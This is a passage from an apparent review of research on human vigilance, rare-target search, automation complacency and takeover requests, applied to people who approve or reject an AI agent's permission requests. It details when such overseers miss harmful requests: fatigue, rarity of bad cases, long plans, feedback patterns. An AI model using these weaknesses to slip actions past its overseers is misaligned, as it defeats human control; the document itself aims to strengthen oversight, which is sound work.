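People seem to keep these expectations after training. In several studies, subjects who had trained with frequent signals did better on a later test than those who had trained with rare ones, however often signals appeared in that test.

The effect of giving people more to watch is harder to predict. When Jerison had subjects monitor three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues had subjects watch 6 to 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although the subjects still missed signals. Training may explain some of the disagreement. Fisk and Schneider had subjects practise one kind of detection for several hundred trials until it became automatic, and their performance then stayed steady throughout the session.

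Longer and more realistic watches give mixed results. Pigeau and colleagues inserted simulated aircraft into the live display that North American air defence operators use to identify planes entering Canadian airspace. Detection fell over the watch only among operators on the shift from midnight to 7 a.m. A decline confined to the night shift seems at least partly a problem of sleep, though See regards the result as entirely consistent with laboratory findings. In a ship simulator, 30 bridge officers took a short attention test before and after each four-hour watch. They reacted more slowly and had more lapses after the watch.

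### Poorer discrimination or a stricter criterion

A fall in detections could come from lower sensitivity or from a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity. That same year, J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity, using a clock whose hand occasionally paused.

In 1979, Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile conflicting earlier results. He had subjects listen to sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute. Some listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, while others had to remember how loud the usual tone was and listen for a slightly louder one. The criterion rose in all four conditions, but sensitivity (d′) fell only when the task combined the fast rate with the need to remember a standard. His review of earlier studies found the same pattern.

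See and three colleagues challenged this in a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions. The average drop between the first and last periods was 0.71, in units based on the spread of the scores. The drop was 0.72 in fast tasks that required subjects to remember a physical standard, such as a brightness, but 0.91 in slow tasks that required no such memory, where Parasuraman's rule predicts no loss. Only seven conditions were of the latter kind, so the 0.91 figure is imprecise. A regression also showed that the effects of event rate, memory and type of stimulus depend on one another, so no simple rule fits all the tasks.

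Many of these measured losses may be artefacts. People keeping watch raise very few false alarms, and at such low rates a stricter criterion for reporting a signal looks like poorer discrimination, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate*. In an invented example, a subject's true d′ stays at 4 while the threshold for reporting a signal rises from 3.0 in one period to 3.5 in the next. Hits fall from 84 to 69 percent. The true false-alarm rate also falls, from 0.13 to 0.02 percent, but with only 200 non-signals in each period, the experimenter will probably see no false alarms in either. Because d′ has no finite value when the false-alarm rate is zero, researchers often count half a false alarm instead. The calculated d′ then drops from 3.8 to 3.3, although the true d′ has not changed.

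Thomson, Besner and Smilek tested this idea in 2016 by making false alarms more likely. Their subjects watched a series of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, some of the other words named animals without four legs, which are easy to mistake for targets. When the researchers counted all the words, sensitivity seemed to fall. When they counted only the targets and these similar non-targets, sensitivity stayed steady and the criterion still rose. Fraulini and colleagues objected to the paper's theory and methods, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that it leaves out much of the older evidence.

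In a newer method, researchers vary the strength of the signals and plot the share of "yes" answers against strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, and poorer discrimination makes it less steep. If attention lapses on some trials, so that the answer doesn't depend on what is on the screen, the curve levels off below 100 percent. McCarley and Yamani (2021) used this method in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* and found evidence of all three changes in 99 young adults. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, reanalysed data from 553 people on another task and concluded that the general causes were changes in the criterion and in the lapse rate.

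In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) describe the largest experiment designed to provoke a loss of sensitivity, and they did not find one. They showed 356 people a pair of small marks in flickering visual noise 40 times a minute, and asked them to report when the marks were more than a certain distance apart. Over time the subjects became stricter about what they reported, lapsed more often and, when guessing, guessed "yes" less often. Comparing models gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study and traced its apparent loss of sensitivity to a badly specified model.

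Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, reached a similar result with a different task. Subjects judged whether each image in a stream stayed on screen for a short or a long time, and one in ten was long. Because subjects had to answer every time, the researchers could tell a considered "short" from a failure to respond. The criterion rose from one five-minute block to the next, with no detectable change in d′.

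These results suggest that the criterion and lapses are most likely the main causes, though Klein and Feltmate reasonably warn against ruling out a loss of sensitivity in every task. A stricter criterion mostly makes people miss borderline cases, while lapses make them miss obvious ones too. An overseer who approves one request in ten without reading it will miss a tenth of the bad ones, and clearer wording will not prevent those misses.

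### Rival explanations

According to resource theory, attention draws on a limited supply, which continuous watching uses up faster than it can recover. This fits the finding that people do worse with fast streams and with tasks that load memory. It also fits studies cited by Grier et al. (2003), in which subjects gave tedious watching tasks high scores on NASA's questionnaire for mental workload. But a shrinking supply of attention should also make people worse at telling signals from non-signals. The 2026 experiment with 356 subjects is therefore hard to reconcile with the theory, since its fast pace and visual noise were meant to use up attention, yet sensitivity did not fall.

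An older explanation, underload, is that the task is so dull that people become drowsy or stop engaging with it. The workload ratings count against this, and so does *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, an experiment by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, with a simulated radar display. Performance held up at the two lower loads, but with 16 targets on the screen, subjects took longer to detect signals as time went on, and a major change in arousal did not seem to be the reason. A related explanation, mindlessness, is that people keep responding out of routine while their attention is elsewhere. This fits the evidence better because it would explain the rise in lapses and does not require people to find the task easy.

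According to the opportunity-cost account, people keep comparing the value of watching with the value of thinking about something else, and their attention shifts when the alternative seems better. Experiments by Drody and colleagues and by Schwartzman and colleagues favour this view. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) reports that greater motivation and interest reduced both the decline in performance and the growth of mind wandering and media multitasking. It is harder to explain on this account why Mackworth could not improve performance by urging people to concentrate, or why airmen hunting submarines missed signals. A defender could answer that telling people to concentrate does not make the task more rewarding.

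A fourth account, expectancy, directly explains why the criterion should rise, which the other three do not. People start out expecting too many signals and become more reluctant to report one as they learn how rare signals are. Craig found support for this in the results of 30 published studies, where subjects at first reported more signals than there were and then came closer to the true number. However, expectancy does not easily explain the effect of Mackworth's telephone call, because a call gives the subject no new information about how often the hand makes a double jump. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that several of these causes operate together, in proportions that depend on the task and the person.

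### What carries over to an overseer

Signals that counted as rare in these experiments would be frequent for most overseers. Mackworth showed his subjects 48 signals in two hours. An engineer who receives a dozen requests a year, 2 percent of them bad, would need 200 years to receive 48 bad ones. The subjects also watched without a break, whereas many overseers do something else until a request arrives.

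Most of the tasks tested eyesight or hearing, while judging an AI's request usually requires reading and reasoning. Results for tasks that require thought are inconsistent. In 1984, Warm and colleagues showed people pairs of digits and found that detections fell over time when the rule for a signal was simple, but rose when it was more complicated. Others failed to reproduce the rise. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, gave subjects 1.5 seconds to look at four three-digit readings and judge whether their average was typical of a signal. During the session, lapses increased and "yes" guesses decreased, but subjects also got better at estimating the average. These changes partly cancelled out, so their answers changed little. Judgments that depend on thought may therefore decline less over time than judgments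 about faint lights and sounds, although checking a request such as a plan to delete a database takes much longer than 1.5 seconds.

The findings apply most directly to a person who must notice trouble without a prompt, such as someone watching a coding agent's actions scroll past. The actions come quickly and at irregular intervals, few are harmful, and the watcher has to compare each one with their memory of what the agent may do. Laboratory subjects do worst under these conditions. Professional experience does not remove the problem. Donald and Donald had 42 working camera operators look for four kinds of behaviour in a 90-minute video from diamond-processing plants. About 23 percent lost concentration in the first half-hour and 60 percent in the second. See suggests giving sentries photographs of real and false intrusions, so that they can compare what they see with a picture instead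 of a memory. A developer could similarly show the agent's permissions next to its actions.

For an overseer on standby, who only has to respond to an alert, event rate and memory load during the wait hardly matter. Tiredness still matters, and results from the air defence night shift and the ship's bridge suggest that responses are slower or poorer at 4 a.m. or at the end of a long shift. The alert's duration matters too. Warm and colleagues found in 1970 that people caught fewer than a quarter of half-second signals but nearly all of those lasting four seconds or more. A request that stays on the screen until someone answers it should rarely go unseen, though people can learn to ignore even persistent alerts. As an example, See cites the death of a heart patient in Boston in 2010 after nurses had tuned out alarms for 20 minutes.

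The vigilance decrement itself should not affect an overseer whom the agent calls with a clear question, because that person has not been keeping watch. The overseer also does not have to spot a brief signal among similar events. The request may even improve the overseer's performance, as the telephone call did for Mackworth's subjects.

The effect of signal probability is harder to dismiss, because it shifts people's criterion for reporting a signal and does not depend on tiredness. Subjects tested by Skinner and colleagues had to give a judgment every time, as an overseer does, and they still became more reluctant to report the rare case. Someone who answers a hundred permission prompts in an afternoon, nearly all of them harmless, is in much the same position. The effect may not carry over to someone who answers one prompt a month, because these experiments packed hundreds of judgments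 into a session, without weeks between them for expectations to fade.

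## Experiments on searching for rare targets

In a typical visual search experiment, unlike many vigilance tasks, the picture stays on the screen until the person says whether it contains the target. People still miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

### How many more targets people miss

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated the effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task, in which people looked for tools among pictures of other objects. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports these figures and lists later demonstrations with letters, driving hazards, mammograms and pictures of skin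 lesions.

The threshold formula for an overseer who minimises mistakes would predict more misses when targets are rare. A person with a d′ of 3 and no bias at a prevalence of 50 percent would miss 7 percent of the targets, as the subjects did. To make as few mistakes as possible at a prevalence of 1 percent, the same person would have to raise the criterion until they missed 51 percent. The subjects missed 30 percent, so if a stricter criterion was the only cause, they raised it to well below the level that the formula recommends. However, this comparison counts all mistakes as equally bad, and nobody would consider missing a bomb or a tumour only as bad as a false alarm.

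### Stopping early and demanding more evidence

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, explain the extra misses with two thresholds. In simplified form, a search runs like this:

1. The person looks at one object and judges how much it resembles the target.
2. If the evidence exceeds the decision criterion, the person answers "present".
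3. If not, the person goes on to another object, unless the search has already lasted long enough to reach the quitting threshold.
4. At the quitting threshold, the person gives up and answers "absent".

When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner. Wolfe and Van Wert found that varying the prevalence of targets changed people's criterion and the time they took to answer "absent", but not their sensitivity (d′) or the time they took to answer "present".

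Small changes in both thresholds are enough to produce the 2005 result. In an invented example, a person who expects many targets looks at every object and recognises 93 percent of the targets. When targets become rare, the same person gives up before reaching the target in 15 percent of the pictures that have one, and recognises 82 percent of the targets they look at. The hit rate is then 0.85 × 0.82, or about 70 percent.

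Eye-tracking studies have found both changes. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019), searchers look at fewer objects as targets become rarer. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work which found that people often never look at a rare target, and that when they do, they are more likely to dismiss it than if it were common. The balance varies with the task. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) found that early quitting did not explain why people miss more targets in moving displays when targets are rare.

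An overseer can go wrong at either threshold. They may stop reading after the agent's reassuring summary and never get to the line that names the wrong file, or they may read that line but think it too weak a reason to hold up the work.

People differ a lot in how long they keep looking and how well they do. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, had 141 students look for a T among 24 similar shapes. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate averaged 56 percentage points when half of the displays contained the T and 40 points when a tenth did. Students who took longer to answer "absent" did much better on the rare targets (a correlation of 0.79). Those who did well on common targets also tended to do well on rare ones (0.67), which is useful because an employer can measure performance on common targets in a few minutes. Peltier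 and Becker also describe an earlier experiment with 40 people, in which eight found every rare target and three found none.

In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff proposed a less worrying explanation, that people see the target but press "absent" out of habit. When they let people correct their last answer, the effect of rarity on misses vanished. Peltier and Becker report that other researchers could not reproduce this result, and that Mitroff himself later published evidence of the effect. An undo button for approvals would therefore probably not prevent most misses, even if it helped people correct accidental presses.

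### The size of the effect across studies

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a low prevalence, most often between 2 and 5 percent, with one of about 50 percent. They express the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of scores between people. A negative g for the criterion means that people demanded more evidence when targets were rare.

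| Quantity | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Change in criterion (g) | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 |
| Change in sensitivity (g) | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 |
| Extra criterion change with feedback after each answer | −0.97 | −1.86 to −0.08 |
| Extra criterion change with feedback after each block of trials | 0.14 | −0.27 to 0.55 |
| Extra criterion change per percentage point of difference in prevalence | −0.054 | −0.096 to −0.013 |

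A g of −1.80 is very large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person searching for rare targets is stricter than about 96 percent of people searching for common ones. There is no reliable change in sensitivity. The shift in criterion also seems to be gradual, with no jump at the point where a target is called "rare". Based on the last row of the table, going from a prevalence of 20 percent to 2 percent would add about 1.0 to the change in criterion.

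The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Feedback at the end of a block made no detectable difference, but all six estimates of its effect come from a single publication. The shift did not differ reliably between professionals and novices, or between tasks with and without time limits.

The estimate of 1.80 may be too high for an overseer at work. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals reject small studies with unexciting results, though Caruso and colleagues think differences between the experiments are a more likely cause. They also left out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, because the original papers did not report enough data. They warn that laboratory experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect for workplaces that give little. The direction of the shift is much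 more certain than its size, since the range in which they expect the results of future studies to fall, −3.50 to −0.10, is entirely negative.

### Mind wandering

Dewis and colleagues suggest instead that people get bored during long runs of pictures without a target, start thinking about something else, and miss the target when it comes. To test this, they had 60 people look for a T of a certain colour among Ls in 1,420 pictures. The T appeared in a tenth of the pictures for 27 of the people and in half of them for the other 33. After a quarter of the pictures, the program asked people whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. It never told them whether their answers were right, since people who knew they had just made a mistake might blame it on a wandering mind.

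People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and this effect was larger in the group with rare targets. Dewis and colleagues compared statistical models of the misses, and the best-fitting one included mind wandering but not prevalence. It outperformed the models that included both by factors of about 8 to 10. They conclude that mind wandering explains most of the low-prevalence effect, although they think prevalence probably has some direct influence too.

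The evidence for "most" is weaker than it looks. The researchers assigned people to a prevalence at random, but they could only ask people whether their minds had wandered, so they cannot be sure that mind wandering caused the misses. Their models also gave each person their own baseline accuracy. Because each person saw only one prevalence, these baselines can absorb the difference between the two groups, and a model that leaves out prevalence then does almost as well. On a second measure, which estimates how well each model would predict new data, the leading models were practically tied. In the pictures without a target, which were nine tenths of those the low-prevalence group saw, that group's minds did not clearly wander more often than the other group's.

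Mind wandering also doesn't match the low-prevalence results. It was associated with more false alarms and slower "absent" answers, whereas the low-prevalence group raised fewer false alarms and answered "absent" faster.

The meta-analysis gives another reason to doubt that lapses of attention cause most of the extra misses, because d′ hardly changed across its 29 publications. For lapses alone to raise a person's misses from 7 to 30 percent, the person would have to answer "absent" without looking at about a quarter of the pictures. That would lower both hits and false alarms. If the person's false alarm rate also started at 7 percent, the measured d′ would fall from 2.95 to about 2.1.

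Both accounts can be partly right. A person may demand more evidence while paying attention and also have occasional lapses of attention, which is roughly what the newer vigilance experiments found. The 2024 study *Errors in visual search* supports a role for lapses, because people missed clearly visible targets almost completely at random. Its authors expect that little besides more time and attention would prevent such misses.

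### When people start to see more bad cases

Sometimes rarity has the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some students, who began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. When blue dots became more common instead, students were less willing to call a dot blue. The drift persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they told people to be consistent and paid them for it.

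Another experiment in the series resembles an overseer's job more closely than any other in this literature. Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short proposals for studies on volunteers. Online raters had already sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it cured itching, and record their reaction when it made them itch. For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals fell in stages from a third to about 4 percent. By the end, these students had lowered their criterion, in signal detection terms, and were rejecting ambiguous proposals that they would have approved at the start, while the other students judged as before.

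*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) explains why the two lines of research disagree. Levari's students never learned whether they were right, whereas people in many search experiments did. The study repeated the dot experiment, lowering the share of blue dots from 50 to 10 percent. The same people became less willing to call a dot blue when they got feedback after every answer, and more willing when they got none. The result was similar for shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, except that people who had just finished a session with feedback stayed strict in the next session without it.

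A hypothetical example shows how feedback could do this. A person catches 90 percent of targets and raises false alarms on 10 percent of everything else.

| In 100 trials | Targets in 50 | Targets in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms | 5 | 9 |
| "Target" answers in all | 50 | 18 |

With feedback, the person learns that nine mistakes in ten are now false alarms and becomes more cautious about answering "target". Without feedback, the person notices only that "target" answers have dropped from 50 to 18. That could mean targets have become rarer or the person has become too strict, and someone who suspects they have become too strict will answer "target" more readily. Lyu and colleagues think people make these adjustments without much conscious thought.

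When blue dots were rare and people got feedback, they sometimes answered "not blue" even to the bluest dots. A shifted boundary does not explain these answers, which are more like the lapses and hasty answers in search experiments.

Feedback seems to matter in search as well. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), people looked for a T among Ls in blocks where 80 or 20 percent of the displays contained one. The 106 people who got feedback missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rarer. The 98 who got none showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms. Yet Dewis and colleagues also gave no feedback, and their subjects did miss more of the rare targets. Cox's subjects saw both prevalences, while theirs saw only one and so had no earlier rate of "present" answers to compare with. That might explain the difference, but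 nobody seems to have tested it.

### Professionals and very rare targets

Radiologists are trained to find cancer and have a strong reason to avoid misses, but in one study they still missed more cancers when cancer was rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) reports that about three or four in every thousand women screened in North America have breast cancer. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) mixed 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, so that cancer stayed about as rare as usual. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a test session, where half the cases had cancer. The trade-press summary *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent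 of the same cancers in the test session.

Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* points out that these figures do not measure how many cancers the hospital misses, because Evans and colleagues picked the cases for the study. The article suggests that rarity may be responsible for about half of the cancers that screening misses. That estimate ignores an important difference between the clinic and the study other than prevalence. In the study, no healthy woman would have to come back for more tests after a false alarm, so the radiologists could freely report anything suspicious.

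Other professionals show the effect too. Caruso and colleagues cite research that found it in newly trained airport screeners and cytologists, who check cervical smears for abnormal cells. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) compared experts and novices at telling cancerous blood cells from normal ones. When cancerous cells were rare, both groups became stricter about calling a cell cancerous if they got feedback, but neither group changed reliably without it. Expertise presumably helps people tell the cells apart, but it did not stop their criterion from shifting.

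Most experiments don't go below a prevalence of 1 or 2 percent, because testing rarer targets requires an enormous number of trials. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) avoided this problem by using data from a phone game in which people screen baggage for illegal items. Of the 78 kinds of illegal item in the game, 30 appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players found 27 percent of these, compared with 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had the least practice with the rarest items, so part of the gap may come from not knowing what those items look like.

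These results apply to the rarity of each kind of target as well as to the rarity of targets overall, which limits how much a filter can help an overseer. Suppose a filter raises the share of bad requests to 15 percent, and one bad request in a hundred would send customer records to an outsider. The overseer then sees that kind of request in only 0.15 percent of cases, the same rarity as in the game. Practice at refusing other bad requests, such as risky deletions, may do little to help the overseer catch it.

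### From pictures to proposed actions

An agent has usually singled out the action it wants judged, so the overseer does not have to find it among 20 other objects, and the quitting threshold may hardly matter for a one-line request. It matters more when the request comes with a long plan or a log of the night's work, because the overseer then has to search the text for whatever is wrong and decide when to stop. This search can also extend beyond the request, whereas a picture in a search experiment contains all the evidence. An engineer who wants to know whether anything still uses an old database may have to check other files, and giving up early would mean not opening them.

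The criterion should matter for requests of any length, since it also shifts when people judge only one thing. The table compares results from different tasks when targets became rare. The results for faces, road hazards and skin lesions come from the review by Caruso and colleagues, and those for fingerprints from Lyu and colleagues.

| Task | With feedback after each answer | Without feedback |
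|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a dot is blue | Stricter | Looser |
| Deciding whether two unfamiliar faces match | More misses | No low-prevalence effect |
| Matching fingerprints (professional examiners) | More misses | No effect in either direction |
| Identifying cancerous blood cells | Stricter | No reliable change |
| Spotting road hazards | More misses | No low-prevalence effect |
| Classifying skin lesions | Stricter | Slightly looser |
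| Approving research proposals | Not tested | Looser |

The low-prevalence effect therefore extends beyond crowded pictures to comparisons and classifications of single items and to changing scenes. In these tasks it appeared only with feedback. The only task in the table that involves reading and approving proposals has no result with feedback. The idea that rarity makes people more lenient towards written requests is therefore still a guess, though the pattern in the other rows makes it a reasonable one.

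Few overseers get the complete feedback that these experiments provide. People usually see that a harmless action they approved broke nothing, but they seldom learn whether an action they refused would have done damage, and may notice only that the work is late. Damage from a mistaken approval can surface months later or in another department. Lyu and colleagues note that nobody knows how partial or delayed feedback affects the criterion. An engineer who approves a hundred prompts in an afternoon and sees every action succeed is probably close to the condition with feedback, and likely to become too lenient. A reviewer who judges an agent's plans and never learns the outcome is more like the students on the ethics board, who ended up rejecting proposals they would once have approved.

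## Simulator studies of people called back to control

In the search experiments, people only had to look at pictures. An overseer usually has other work and gets a request after a machine has been running the job for some time. Researchers have studied people in that position for decades, using simulated cockpits, control rooms and cars.

The simulator experiments follow two designs. In one, the automation fails without warning and the person has to notice. In the other, the automation alerts the person that help is needed, and the researchers measure what the person does next. The second design is closer to an agent that stops to ask, but the first also applies to agents, because they can make mistakes without recognising them.

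### Noticing that the automation has failed

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 subjects use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The subjects steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the subjects had to catch those. Its reliability was constantly high or constantly low for some subjects, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, subjects whose routine had constant reliability were much worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed.

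Researchers call this automation complacency, and it seems to depend largely on how people divide their attention between tasks. When Parasuraman and colleagues gave people only the monitoring task, participants caught the failures very efficiently, however the routine's reliability varied. Participants missed failures only when they also had to attend to steering and fuel. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) quotes a definition from the US scheme that collects pilots' incident reports, which makes complacency sound like a fault of character by describing it as self-satisfaction that rests on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state".

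A small change in that division can matter a lot. Suppose a warning stays on the screen for ten seconds. Someone who glances at it every ten seconds will see every warning. If the routine seems dependable and they start to glance only every 30 seconds, they will see one warning in three. They are as busy as before, but have moved their glances to the tasks that regularly need them. This may be the right choice if failures are rare and do little harm, so it is hard to say when the assumption in the definition is "unjustified".

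Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also give attention the central role. Their review found that experts as well as novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome this. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that handing the task back to people at intervals does improve their monitoring. Some people are more prone to complacency than others. In an experiment with 40 students that Gawron describes, those who scored high on a questionnaire about their tendency to rely on machines did worse at monitoring.

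The automation in the 1993 experiments failed repeatedly. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once in a half-hour session, which is closer to an overseer's situation. More people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, used automation about as reliable as real systems. Their subjects flew by hand while watching several simulated aircraft displays for failures, and the researchers also tested whether they would detect a single failure over three sessions. Realistic reliability severely impaired monitoring, especially when the displays were hard to interpret. Monitoring also got worse as people gained experience with the system, so familiarity with an agent may make its overseer less watchful. In Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The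 Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, people who trusted the automation more monitored it less well. Trust may not be the cause, because greater reliability both raised trust and worsened monitoring.

Single-failure experiments are realistic, but they are imprecise because each person provides only one answer. A second failure would provide more data, but by then people would know that the automation can fail.

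People may keep using an automatic aid even when it is obviously failing. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which people could choose whether to let an aid sort characters into letters and numbers. When the aid began to fail, students used it as much as before. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using it throughout the failure period.

### What a person has to rebuild

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that makes recommendations from stored rules. When the expert system failed, people who had a poor grasp of the situation took longer to decide. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason for the poor grasp was that people had become passive, following the machine's choices instead of making their own. If so, more frequent glances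 would not solve the whole problem. People lost less of their grasp when they kept more control over the task.

Slides by SA Technologies divide the out-of-the-loop problem into detecting that a system has failed and understanding its state. An AI's request helps only with detection. The engineer whom the agent wakes at 5 a.m. knows that a decision is needed, but does not yet know what has happened to the servers.

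Researchers call the missing knowledge situation awareness. Gawron gives Endsley's three levels of it: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. In the example of the old database, the engineer might need to work out the following:

- **What is happening.** No program has connected to the database since midnight.
- **Why.** At midnight the agent switched off the old web server, which was the program that used to connect. The silence is therefore no evidence that the database is useless.
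- **What comes next.** In three days the monthly billing program will look for customer records there.

An overseer who stops at the first level will read the request correctly and still approve the deletion. According to Gawron, Endsley's analysis of aviation accidents found errors at all three levels, though most involved a failure to watch or detect something. In a companion study of 143 reported incidents, the most common problem was a failure to monitor, usually because another task had distracted the pilot. A system that reliably asks for help could prevent many of these errors, but the person would still have to work out the causes and consequences.

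### How much the automation had been doing

If people lose track because the machine makes the choices, they should do worse after a failure when the machine had been doing more. This prediction is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments and defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). DOA stands for degree of automation, which is higher when the machine takes on more stages of the work or leaves the person less say in them.

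For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the system by their degree of automation and compared this ranking with a ranking of people's results. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| With more automation | Average rank correlation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 | 16 |
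| Performance after it breaks down and people take over | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

More automation therefore helped while it worked and tended to hurt when it broke down. The correlations don't show how large the losses were, because the researchers ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly and ignored the size of the difference. The losses after breakdowns were also less consistent than the average suggests, since several of the nine experiments found none.

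The losses were most consistent when the extra automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In those experiments, of which there were at most six, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. An agent that asks for approval to delete a database has already chosen an action. If it instead reported what it had found and let the overseer decide what to do, it would only be analysing information, at least for that decision.

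All but four of the 18 experiments used students, so the effect might not hold for professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews ran tests on the plant's pressure relief system using a computer system with one manual version and three increasingly automated ones. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled it no worse, and their situation awareness was better by the researchers' measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect is of little use to designers of complex systems.

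Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test, mainly because the valve failed and the automation did not. They also object that the awareness measure tested whether crews knew which readings mattered, when the crews needed to know what the readings were. Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a loss, and the operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces.

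The objection about the valve partly counts in the study's favour when the requests come from an AI. An agent that stops to ask may be working properly but have run into an outside problem, like the stuck valve, and it can then help the overseer investigate. The nuclear study is the closer match for such cases. When the agent is wrong about the situation, as it was when Grigorev lost his database, the 2014 meta-analysis is a better guide, because the person has to do without the help they have come to rely on.

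### Takeover requests in cars

The largest body of research on automation that asks for help comes from driving. A car with conditional automation drives itself until it meets something it cannot handle, such as missing lane markings or a crashed vehicle ahead. It then issues a takeover request, typically a sound, a visual message or a vibration. The driver, who may have been reading or watching a video, has a limited time to respond.

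Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of them in driving simulators. The mean was 2.72 seconds, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, according to Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. Near the fast end, people had to brake when they saw a red stop sign, while those at the slow end had a 60-second countdown.

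Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and when the request came as a sound or a vibration. They were slower when they had been holding a device or looking away from the road. Age made no consistent difference. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, estimates that takeover alerts shorten response time by about 65 percent.

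Drivers also respond more slowly when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues summarise an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which gives the average response time for the four most common time limits. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Time available | Average takeover time | Share of the time used |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds | 38% |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 51% |
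| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 45% |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds | 43% |

A takeover time therefore reflects how quickly people think they need to respond, as well as how quickly they can. Zhang and colleagues call for more research on this difference between ability and motivation.

### Fast answers and good ones

Takeover time is a poor measure of whether the driver did the right thing. Researchers typically stop timing when the driver turns the steering wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake more than a tenth of the way. A driver who swerves into the next lane after one second, without looking, records a shorter time than one who checks the mirror and brakes after three seconds.

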